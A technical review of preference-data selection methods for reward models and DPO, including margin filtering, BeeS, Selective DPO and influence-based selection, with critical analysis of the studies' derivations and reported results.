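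Sorting by signed margin would produce below-chance accuracy even if there were no labelling errors. Suppose every pair has a true gap of 1 and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The worse response then wins 27% of the time. A perfect scorer gives those pairs a margin of −1 and the rest a margin of +1, so the lowest quarter of the dataset contains only pairs in which the worse response won, and a model trained on it learns to prefer worse responses. A quarter of HH-RLHF could therefore have negative margins without any labelling errors. The size of the negative margins is better evidence of error. One pair in the dataset has an average margin of −5.86, and if the reward models' scale is roughly right, the worse response would win by chance about once in 350 comparisons with a gap that large.

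The near-zero slices may also contain more wrong labels than a random sample of close pairs would. The ten reward models had trained on the same labels that they later scored, and training on a pair raises its margin. If a pair's margin is still near zero after training, the rest of the data probably pointed slightly against its label.

### Does a wide gap make the loss more accurate?

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, offer a theoretical reason to filter. (They are not the team behind *Curriculum-RLAIF*.) If annotators labelled one pair many times and the better response won with probability $p$, the loss would weigh both outcomes:

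$$-\big[p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score margin. Most datasets have one label per pair, which gives $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ instead. The two losses differ by $(1-p)\Delta$. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the data, and arrive at

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\text{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The first factor shrinks when the better response wins reliably and when $p$ varies little between pairs. The paper concludes that the best data have large, consistent margins.

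The last step of the derivation splits the average of a product into a product of averages, which requires $p$ and $\Delta$ to be unrelated. But $p$ equals $\sigma(\Delta)$ in the paper's own set-up. Without the split, each pair contributes $(1-\sigma(\Delta))^2\Delta^2$:

| Gap | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the loss | 0 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.005 |

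An exact tie adds no error, because its loss is 0.69 whichever response is labelled as preferred. The corrected argument is a reason to choose pairs with wide gaps over pairs with moderate ones, but not a reason to drop ties.

The derivation also assumes that the response more likely to win is always labeled the winner. If the label is instead drawn at random according to the win probability, the one-label loss is correct on average and its only error is variance. That variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, which is also the expression for the information a pair gives about the overall scale of the reward, and it peaks at a gap of 2.4. Filtering out pairs to reduce this noise would therefore remove the pairs that are most informative about scale.

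A related argument about the gradient is stronger. Treating a single label as certain gives a gradient of $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ pushing the two scores apart, whereas averaging over many labels would give $p-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $p$ is the share of labels favoring the chosen response. The excess is $1-p$, which is 0.5 at a tie, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. A single label therefore distorts the gradient most at a tie, but over a large dataset these errors tend to cancel across similar pairs.

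### What the filter did to reward models and to DPO

Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on about 120,000 HH-RLHF pairs and used it to compute the absolute score margin of each of those pairs. They kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs, widest margins first, and trained a second reward model on them for use in reinforcement learning. For DPO, they replaced the score margin with the absolute implicit margin of a DPO model trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the final models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses on 512 test prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent, with the share of data kept in brackets:

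| Training data | OpenLLaMA 3B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 44.1 | 53.1 | 47.1 | 53.1 |
| All pairs | 64.8 | 80.1 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Best random subset | 61.5 (70%) | 80.5 (40%) | 68.8 (60%) | 62.2 (90%) |
| Best wide-margin subset | 69.9 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) | 73.6 (60%) |

Each subset row reports the best test result among several subset sizes, while the full dataset has only one size. On Mistral, this selection was enough for random deletion to beat the full dataset by 4.5 points. The wide-margin subsets beat the best random ones by 6 to 11 points, with a standard error of nearly 3 points. That lead is harder to attribute to this selection, since both results were picked the same way. Keeping only the pairs with the narrowest margins produced reward models with an accuracy below 50%.

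The best shares, 40% to 60%, fit the earlier finding that the lowest 40% of HH-RLHF is useless or harmful. But the two filters do not remove the same pairs, because a filter on absolute margins keeps pairs that the reward model scores strongly against the label. When GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs twelve times each, it agreed with the original label on fewer than half of the fifth with the narrowest margins and 83% of the fifth with the widest, so some disputed labels probably survive the filter.

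Filtering hardly changed how accurately the reward models ranked test pairs, but it raised what the paper calls calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the model assigns to the chosen response. Lin and colleagues take this to confirm that low-margin data impair a reward model. However, doubling all of a model's scores would usually raise this average without changing any rankings.

The gains in win rate may have a similar cause, because more widely spread scores act like a lower drift penalty, which can help if the original training kept the model too close to its starting point. Rescaling the scores of the reward model trained on all pairs would test this explanation. Until someone does, the experiment is good evidence that filtering by margin can improve the final model, but weak evidence that it produces a reward model that judges answers better.

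### Two scorers, two rankings

How well a filter works depends on its scorer, and different scorers can give the same pair very different margins. Deng and colleagues computed two margins for every pair in UltraFeedback. The score margin came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which ranked first in its size class on the public RewardBench leaderboard. The implicit margin came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO training on 2,000 random pairs. The two margins were only weakly correlated. Pairs with a high implicit margin had score margins across the whole range, including strongly negative values, and vice versa. They found the same pattern on their other datasets.

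A weak correlation between the two margins limits how accurate both can be. If that correlation were 0.2, for example, the margins could not both have a correlation above 0.77 with the true gap. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the true gap.

Implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model agreed closely, so a small model can replace a larger one when computing them. The agreement is not evidence that either set of margins is accurate, because models from the same family can share errors.

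Outside scores can also conflict with each other. The pairs mentioned earlier that one strong reward model scored as clear and another as ambiguous came from Deng and colleagues, who sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. So a pair built to have the widest possible gap may be a near-tie by another reasonable standard.

### Combining the margins

Deng and colleagues respond with a selection method called BeeS, which stands for Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection. Their theoretical case for clear gaps is the one about two biases that offset each other, and the method aims for pairs that have a wide margin under every scorer. It works as follows:

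1. Train a small model with DPO on a random sample of 2,000 pairs.
2. Compute the score margin and the implicit margin of every pair in the dataset.
3. Turn each margin $m$ into a number between 0 and 1. Margins at or below a floor $L$ become 0, margins at or above a ceiling $U$ become 1, and the rest become $(m-L)/(U-L)$. The floor is −2, and the ceiling is set near the top of the distribution, typically with fewer than 30 pairs above it.
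4. Combine the two numbers, $P_1$ and $P_2$, as if they were independent pieces of evidence that the label is right:

$$P = \frac{P_1P_2}{P_1P_2 + (1-P_1)(1-P_2)}$$

5. Train on the pairs with the highest $P$.

Take a ceiling of 6 for both margins, a number invented for illustration. A score margin of 4 becomes $(4+2)/8 = 0.75$, and an implicit margin of 0 becomes $2/8 = 0.25$. The products are $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$ and $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, so the combined value is 0.5. Other combinations give:

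| Score margin | Implicit margin | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0.83 |

The combined value is useful for ranking but is not a real probability. Two exact ties get 0.10, although a tie gives no reason to think the label is wrong. The last row also departs from the stated aim of giving low priority to any pair with a low margin from either source. A score margin near the ceiling outweighs a tie on the other measure, so the pair ranks above one with a margin of 3 on both. This should be rare because few pairs come close to the ceiling.

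### A tenth of UltraFeedback against all of it

The main experiment used two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a base version with some fine-tuning on example answers and Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Deng and colleagues trained both with DPO on 6,000 selected pairs, about a tenth of UltraFeedback. They repeated the experiment on a variant of the dataset in which the two responses are the best and worst of five answers from the instruction-tuned model, according to a small reward model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

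| Pairs used | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Resampled, base | Resampled, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Highest score margins, 10% | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Highest implicit margins, 10% | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS, 10% | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

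BeeS gains 5 to 10 points over a random tenth of the data and 1.4 to 4.1 points over the full dataset. Deng and colleagues describe the gain over the full dataset as about 4 points in all four settings, which is true of the raw win rate but not of the length-controlled one. They ran each setting once, and the sampling error of a win rate in this range is about 1.5 points, so the smaller gains over the full dataset could be chance, although BeeS did better in all four settings.

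An outside score alone was less reliable. Training on the pairs with the largest margins in that score gave a worse model than training on the full dataset for the original UltraFeedback, but a better one for the resampled version. Combining the two margins gave the best result in every column, but beat the better single margin by at most 1.3 points.

The study's Low-Gap baseline contains pairs whose two responses overlap with the prompt to a similar degree. It reached 28.2% for the instruction-tuned model on UltraFeedback, ahead of the pairs with the highest score margins. This result is not evidence in favor of near-ties in quality, because the score margins of Low-Gap pairs may be wide or narrow.

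With other instruction-tuned models, training on a tenth of the data selected by BeeS beat training on the full dataset by 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 6.5 points for a Qwen model of about the same size, but by only 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model generated fresh pairs in three successive rounds, keeping 5,000 of the pairs from 20,000 prompts in each round raised the base model's final win rate from 29.0% to 32.3%, though selection had been slightly behind after the first round.

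### What near-ties and contradictions did

In a smaller experiment, Deng and colleagues separated near-ties from contradictions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of each margin's distribution. A near-tie here is a pair with a margin between −1 and 1. The datasets were TL;DR, which contains human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback. The win rates are in per cent:

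| Pairs used | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Score margin: highest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Score margin: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Score margin: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin: highest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
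| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Near-ties were worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. The most negative pairs were worse by 14 to 57 points. Grouping both kinds as "low-margin" therefore makes near-ties look more harmful than they are, because most of the harm comes from the negative pairs. Pang and colleagues also trained on three slices, but their margins cannot be negative.

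Training on clear-gap pairs did not always beat training on random ones. On TL;DR, the pairs with the highest implicit margins gave results 16 points worse than random pairs, and on HH-RLHF, the pairs with the highest score margins gave slightly worse results. The Skywork model had probably seen little data like HH-RLHF, and its margins there are a poor guide to which responses score well on the test.

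The random subset is a fairer baseline for the selected subsets than the row for all pairs. On TL;DR, 2,000 random pairs beat the full set of about 93,000 by almost 10 points. Shorter training must have helped, or at least done less damage, and a selected subset of 2,000 has the same benefit.

The training loss fell quickly on pairs with the highest margins and on pairs with the most negative margins, but stayed high on near-ties. A fast-falling loss therefore doesn't indicate good data, because a model learns consistently wrong labels about as easily as right ones.

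Training on clear-gap subsets is risky when the drift penalty is weak. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1, training on 3,000 BeeS pairs worked as well as training on the full resampled dataset. But when the researchers trained two instruction-tuned models on 6,000 high-margin pairs from UltraFeedback at the same $\beta$, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points. In the Mistral model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1400. That of the rejected responses fell much further, from −600 to −4600, so the implicit margin grew even as both became less likely. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass over the data avoided the breakdown.

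### An outside comparison

In August 2026, Kim, Lian and colleagues independently tested BeeS in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 5% of HH-RLHF, or about 2,200 pairs, treating helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They measured *alignment gain* as the rise in the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. They measured *forgetting* as the drop in the average score on five benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and coding.

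They also tested eight other existing selection methods and one of their own. Six of the eight select example answers for fine-tuning, and all six gave a smaller alignment gain than BeeS on both models and both kinds of data. The other two select preference pairs. Selective DPO, from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, keeps the pairs with the lowest validation loss. PD, short for preference divergence, comes from *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Lin and colleagues use PD to mean preference difference, their absolute margin, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

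Zhang and colleagues start from datasets with separate labels for aspects such as honesty and helpfulness. They train a small reward model for each aspect, score each pair with the models for the other aspects, limit each margin to between −1 and 1, and add the margins up. The divergence is the negative of this sum, so a pair labelled for honesty with margins of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on three other aspects has a divergence of −1.9. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative divergence, where the other aspects agree most strongly with the label. It therefore also selects pairs with clear gaps, but it uses signed margins.

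The table leaves out the six methods for example answers. Each cell shows alignment gain and then forgetting, in percentage points:

| Pairs used | Helpfulness, Llama | Helpfulness, Qwen | Harmlessness, Llama | Harmlessness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 / 5.4 | 3.3 / 2.3 | 8.7 / 5.4 | 8.1 / 1.5 |
| Random 5% | 3.2 / 2.1 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 7.0 / 1.1 | 3.5 / 0.7 |
| BeeS | 4.4 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 1.2 | 9.4 / 3.0 | 6.5 / 1.1 |
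| PD (preference divergence) | 4.6 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 1.5 | 9.7 / 3.3 | 5.4 / 0.7 |
| Selective DPO | 5.6 / 5.2 | 3.4 / 2.2 | 10.5 / 5.4 | 8.9 / 3.4 |
| Balign | 4.6 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.4 | 10.8 / 0.9 | 8.4 / 0.1 |

BeeS beat random selection on alignment gain in all four columns. The claim that a small BeeS subset beats the full dataset held on Llama but not on Qwen. On helpfulness, most of the differences are about as large as the sampling error, which is roughly one point. The test labels come from HH-RLHF itself and share its errors, and the measure is based on which response a model assigns higher probability, not how well it writes.

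BeeS, PD and Selective DPO all caused more forgetting than random selection, though sometimes only slightly, even though training on each 5% subset used the same number of updates, about 50. This agrees with the earlier calculation that wide, consistent margins move a model further per update. A developer who picks clear-gap pairs may need fewer steps or a stronger penalty to preserve the model's other abilities.

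Balign, the team's own method, caused the least forgetting, though the team also tuned it with forgetting in mind. It favours pairs with a small *reference margin*, a small difference in length, and wording unlike that of the general benchmarks. The reference margin is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, both computed with the model before preference training. When Kim and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into fifths by a score based on the size of this margin, forgetting rose from 0.1 points in the lowest fifth to 3.5 in the highest, and alignment gain fell from 3.3 to 1.8. This result supports small margins but does not contradict BeeS, because two responses can be equally probable before training and still differ greatly in quality, so one pair can satisfy both rules.

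### Can a model trained on clear gaps rank close responses?

Picking the best of several samples from a competent model requires telling good answers from slightly better ones. A reward model trained only on pairs with an obvious winner might fail at this even if its overall accuracy is high. Detecting the failure requires measuring accuracy on close test pairs separately.

Wang and colleagues divided their validation pairs into 20 groups by margin and compared reward models trained in different ways, for example with the labels of suspicious pairs reversed or smoothed. The models differed mainly on pairs with margins near or below zero, and performed about equally on the clear-gap pairs. None of the models trained on clear gaps alone, so the comparison does not settle the question. But it does suggest that testing on easy pairs would not reveal whether a model had become worse at judging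 close ones.

A failure on close responses could easily go unnoticed in the overall accuracy as well. Lin and colleagues found about the same accuracy on 1,000 test pairs whether or not they had filtered the training data. If 40% of those pairs are close, with a true gap of 0.2, even a perfect judge would agree with only 55% of their labels, because the other 45% favor the worse response. A model that guessed on every close pair would get 50% of them right, which would lower its overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points compared with the perfect judge's. The sampling error on 1,000 pairs is about 1.5 points, so the test could hardly detect even a complete failure of this kind.

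The labels used for evaluation can also change which model looks better. On the original validation labels, the reward models trained on all the original labels did best. On pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled, the models trained with corrected or smoothed labels were more stable and did better overall. A convincing test would use the majority of several independent labels for each close pair. At a true gap of 0.5, a single label favours the better response 62% of the time, compared with 78% for the majority of nine labels.

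## Dropping the pairs a model finds hardest, or both extremes

A pair's margin on an outside score is the same whichever model trains on it. Two groups of researchers instead measured how the model itself responds to each pair. One group drops the pairs that are hardest for the model to learn. The other drops pairs at both ends of its scale, including those that seem to help the most.

### Ranking pairs by how late a model learns them

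The first method, Selective DPO, comes from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. The researchers trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with DPO, each on ten different samples of UltraFeedback, and tracked 300 held-out pairs. For each pair they recorded the *learned step*, after which its implicit margin stayed above 0.4. Some pairs reached this step almost at once, and others took more than 900 steps. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in all 40 runs, so a pair's difficulty does not depend mainly on the random order of the training data or on which pairs it contained.

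Finding the learned step requires checking every pair after every update. A cheaper measure is the validation loss, which is the pair's DPO loss under a model that never trained on it. Averaged over runs, the two measures have a correlation of about 0.93. Selective DPO uses the cheaper one:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train one model on each half with DPO. Do this three times, which gives six models.
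2. Compute each pair's loss under the three models that did not train on it, and take the average.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss (half the dataset, for UltraFeedback) and train on them from easiest to hardest.

Keeping the scored pairs out of training matters because a model can memorize a wrong label and then give it a low loss.

The researchers tested the effect of hard pairs on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from the data company Argilla. A reward model called ArmoRM compared the models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. In every combination, models did better when trained on the easier pairs, and their performance declined once training reached the hard ones. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Shuffling the easy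 pairs gave about the same result as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

In the main comparison on AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO raised the length-controlled win rate over ordinary DPO from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. These gains are probably inflated, because the researchers took the figures for ordinary DPO from another paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method. They also chose to keep 50% of the pairs after seeing how the win rate changed on the same 805 prompts. The 9.4% difference is a better estimate of the effect because it comes from runs in a single pipeline.

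### Too hard, or mislabelled?

The researchers suggest that the hardest pairs hurt performance because they exceed the model's capacity. Another possible explanation is that many of these pairs have wrong labels. To test this, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped when the model reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise is not the primary cause.

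The test can only rule out that most of the hard pairs are mislabelled. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 pairs, that 30% of the hardest 400 have wrong labels, and that 5% of the other 600 do:

| Treatment of the hardest 400 | Wrong labels | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as they are | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Reverse every label | 310 of 1,000 | 31% |
| Drop | 30 of 600 | 5% |

In this example, labelling errors make the hard pairs harmful, but reversing their labels doubles the number of errors. Reversal helps only if more than half of the affected labels are wrong, while dropping pairs helps whenever they contain more errors than the rest. Wang and colleagues made pairs useful by reversing their labels, but only in the lowest fifth of HH-RLHF, where the margins were negative.

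In a second test, on UltraFeedback, the researchers reversed only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. This is better evidence that label errors aren't the whole explanation, but it depends on ArmoRM finding the errors. ArmoRM's score margins overlapped heavily between easy and difficult pairs, so the correction probably left most of the difficult pairs unchanged.

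Two other results from the study point towards label errors. The drop in performance was larger on UltraFeedback, which contains more mislabelled pairs than the Argilla set. The researchers also read the three Argilla pairs with the highest validation loss and judged two of them to be mislabelled. In one of those two, the prompt asks whether one sentence follows from another and offers three options. The rejected response is "Yes", and the chosen response is a gushing paragraph about how to get to the World Cup that never picks an option. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected responses are written in much the same childish, excited style. A model that has learned from such pairs to avoid the style will have a high loss on the World Cup pair, because that pair's label contradicts the others.

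The pairs around the 60% mark, where performance begins to decline, appear to be labelled correctly, but their tasks are hard for a 7-billion-parameter model. One task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino. Three examples at each level are too few to estimate proportions, but they suggest that the hard part of the ranking begins with difficult pairs and has more labelling errors among the hardest pairs.

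### Larger models can use more of the data

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. The researchers trained each on the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, ten times per size, and fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of pairs used. The curve peaked on average at 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. If the harm came only from a fixed number of wrong labels, one might expect all three models to peak at the same point.

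But each model also ranked the pairs itself, and larger models may rank them more accurately. Suppose that 15% of the pairs are labeled wrongly. If a model ranks all the wrong ones last, dropping 15% of the pairs removes every error, but if it ranks some of them among the correct pairs, removing the same number of errors means dropping more. The peak would then move with model size even if every model could learn every correct pair. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on the 14-billion model's ranking would help separate the two explanations. If capacity sets the limit, the smaller model's peak should stay near 64%.

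The researchers tried the reverse, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking. This helped moderately, but slightly less than using the larger model's own ranking, a result that fits both explanations.

### Longer answers, weaker arithmetic and a rerun

Selective DPO makes models write longer answers, a bias that the researchers acknowledge. For Mistral-7B, the raw win rate rose by 16.4 points and the length-controlled win rate by 12.0. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Selective DPO clearly beat two competing methods on raw win rate but was only comparable to them on length-controlled win rate.

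Dropping the hard pairs can also remove skills from the model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the automatic scoring did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. Llama-3-8B lost 6 points and Gemma-2-9B lost less than 1.

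Pang and colleagues, whose own method keeps small-margin pairs but changes the loss on them, reran Selective DPO as a baseline. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so their figures are comparable with one another but not with the original ones. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate and then the raw one, in per cent:

| Model and data | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 15.1 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 28.9 |
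| Original: Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 18.2 / 15.5 | 24.9 / 25.3 |
| Rerun: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 |
| Rerun: Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 |
| Rerun: Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 5.6 |
| Rerun: Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 |
| Rerun: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, resampled answers | 19.53 / 20.25 | 3.25 / 1.12 |

None of the first four reruns shows a clear gain in length-controlled win rate. On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled win rate stayed about the same, as we would expect if the model had mainly learned to write longer responses.

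The result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is so low that training probably broke down. A poor choice of pairs seldom does this much harm, and in Xiao and colleagues' experiments even the pairs with the narrowest gaps left no model worse than before training. One possible cause is a weak drift penalty, since Selective DPO sets $\beta$ at 0.01, as in the runs where Deng and colleagues' models broke down. Another is that the ranking was made for different data or a different model, since Pang and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the validation losses for this dataset. The failure is a reason to doubt that the recipe is robust, but it is little evidence on whether hard pairs are harmful.

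Selective DPO did better in Kim and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF, but that test measures agreement with the dataset's own labels. Pairs with a low validation loss have labels that agree best with the rest of the dataset, so training on them should do well on this test.

### What one pair does to all the others

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured a pair's value by its effect on other pairs. (This is not the team behind preference divergence.) The exact effect of a pair is the difference between a model trained with it and one trained without it. Measuring this for every pair would take as many training runs as there are pairs, plus one. The influence function estimates it from gradients:

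$$\text{IF}(d) = \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta; d)$$

Here $\ell(\theta;d)$ is the loss on pair $d$, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on a separate set of validation pairs. A training step of size $\eta$ on the pair moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell$, so for a small step the validation loss falls by $\eta \cdot \text{IF}(d)$. A positive influence means that learning this pair also helps with the others, and a negative one means that it sets them back. (The full influence function also corrects for the curvature of the loss, which is too expensive to compute for language models.)

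For DPO, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's, and $m$ the implicit margin. The influence is then

$$\text{IF}(d) = \beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\;\delta \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the average of $\sigma(-m_i)\,\delta_i$ over the validation pairs. The influence is near zero if the model has already learned the pair, if the two responses are so alike that $\delta$ is tiny, or if the pair teaches something unrelated to the validation pairs. It is strongly negative if the pair pushes against them, as a reversed label usually would.

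### Why the middle third trained best

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for five epochs. After each epoch they computed every pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs, divided the training pairs into thirds, and continued training on each third separately. They then followed the loss and the average implicit margin on 300 test pairs:

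- *Lowest influence.* The training loss fell, but the test loss rose and the average test margin dropped below zero. The model was learning to prefer the rejected responses.
- *Highest influence.* The test loss fell at first and then rose, although the average test margin kept growing.
- *Middle.* The test loss fell steadily, and the test margin grew.

The loss and the average margin can rise together if a few margins grow a lot and others shrink, even though a wider margin always means a lower loss on that pair. Two pairs with margins of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If training moves the margins to 6 and −1, the average margin rises to 2.5, but the average loss also rises, to 0.66, because the second pair's loss increases more than the first pair's falls. Zhang and colleagues interpret this combined rise as overfitting to a narrow part of the data, so their *truncated influence function*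 keeps only the pairs between a lower and an upper limit.

They trace the problem to noise in the validation labels, which makes extreme influence scores unreliable. Their derivation shows that noise weakens the correlation between measured and true influence. This would explain why the top third is less valuable than it looks, but not why it is worse than the middle third. Even when a score is a noisy measure of value, the highest-scoring items still have the highest value on average.

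The influence function is accurate only for a small step, which may explain more. It correctly predicts that high-influence pairs lower test loss early in training. But these pairs all push the model in roughly the direction $v$, so repeated training on them moves it too far for the estimate to hold. If this is right, high-influence pairs are good data for a short run. One could test this by stopping training on the top third at its lowest test loss and comparing that loss with the lowest from the middle third.

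### How these measures differ from a score margin

A score margin describes two responses as an outside judge sees them. The validation loss also depends on what the model has learned from the rest of the dataset, and influence on what the pair would teach it next. The table shows the values to expect for four kinds of pair partway through training:

| Pair | Score margin | Validation loss | Influence |
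|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner of a kind the model has learned | Wide | Low | Near zero |
| Two paraphrases | Near zero | About 0.69 | Near zero |
| Right and wrong sum, for a model that cannot add | Wide, if the scorer checks the sum | About 0.69 | Near zero |
| Clear winner with the label reversed | Strongly negative | High | Negative |

Selective DPO drops pairs with reversed labels first. Whether it also drops the ties depends on the cut-off. If a model orders 70% of held-out pairs correctly, those pairs have a loss below 0.69, the loss of an exact tie. Keeping half the pairs then removes the ties, while keeping 81% retains some or all of them. Truncated influence keeps the middle of the scale, where the paraphrases are, so its success is not evidence that near-ties are harmful.

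Studies differ on how closely validation loss follows the score margin. Pang and colleagues found a clear correlation between UltraFeedback's rating margins and the validation losses of three models. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports that margins from both GPT-4 and ArmoRM were poor substitutes for validation loss, because they overlapped so much between easy, medium and difficult pairs. Both findings can hold, since two measures can be correlated over 60,000 pairs and still rank many individual pairs differently.

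### The implicit margin as a stand-in for influence

Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues replaced this calculation with two measures that need no gradients and took about five minutes to compute.

One is the *loss difference*, which is how much the loss on a pair falls after a copy of the model is trained further on the validation pairs. If training on the validation set lowers the loss on a pair, then training on that pair should lower the loss on the validation set, because the dot product of the two gradients is the same in either order.

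The other is the implicit margin after a short period of training. The first step of DPO shows why it can work. With every pair at a weight of one half, the step moves the parameters by $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\beta\,\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average of $\delta$ over the training pairs. The margin of any one pair becomes

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\beta^2\;\bar\delta\cdot\delta$$

A pair's influence at the start of training is $\tfrac{1}{4}\beta^2\,\bar\delta_{\text{val}}\cdot\delta$. If the training and validation pairs are alike on average, the pair's early implicit margin is $2\eta$ times this influence. The margin then measures how far the rest of the data has pushed the model towards the pair's label. The same reasoning applies to the held-out margins in Selective DPO, so early in training, the pairs with high validation loss and the pairs with low influence should mostly be the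 same pairs.

The match between margin and influence does not last. As the model learns individual pairs, a large margin increasingly means that little is left to learn, which brings the influence back towards zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between margin and influence reached 0.67 early in training and fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. The correlation between loss difference and influence weakened less.

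### Results with 52% to 64% of the pairs

The final method keeps a pair only if both measures fall within a middle range. Zhang and colleagues set aside 20% of UltraFeedback for validation, trained five models with DPO on selections from the rest, and compared the models' answers with those they gave before preference training. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval prompts, in per cent. The two filters keep the pairs with the widest score margins, and every selection for a model has the same size:

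| Pairs used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 64% | 64% | 64% | 52% | 56% |
| All pairs | 78.4 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 66.2 | 73.5 |
| Random | 75.9 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4 rating margin | 81.1 | 63.8 | 67.1 | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| Reward model margin | 83.8 | 69.4 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Middle range of both measures | 87.1 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 85.2 |

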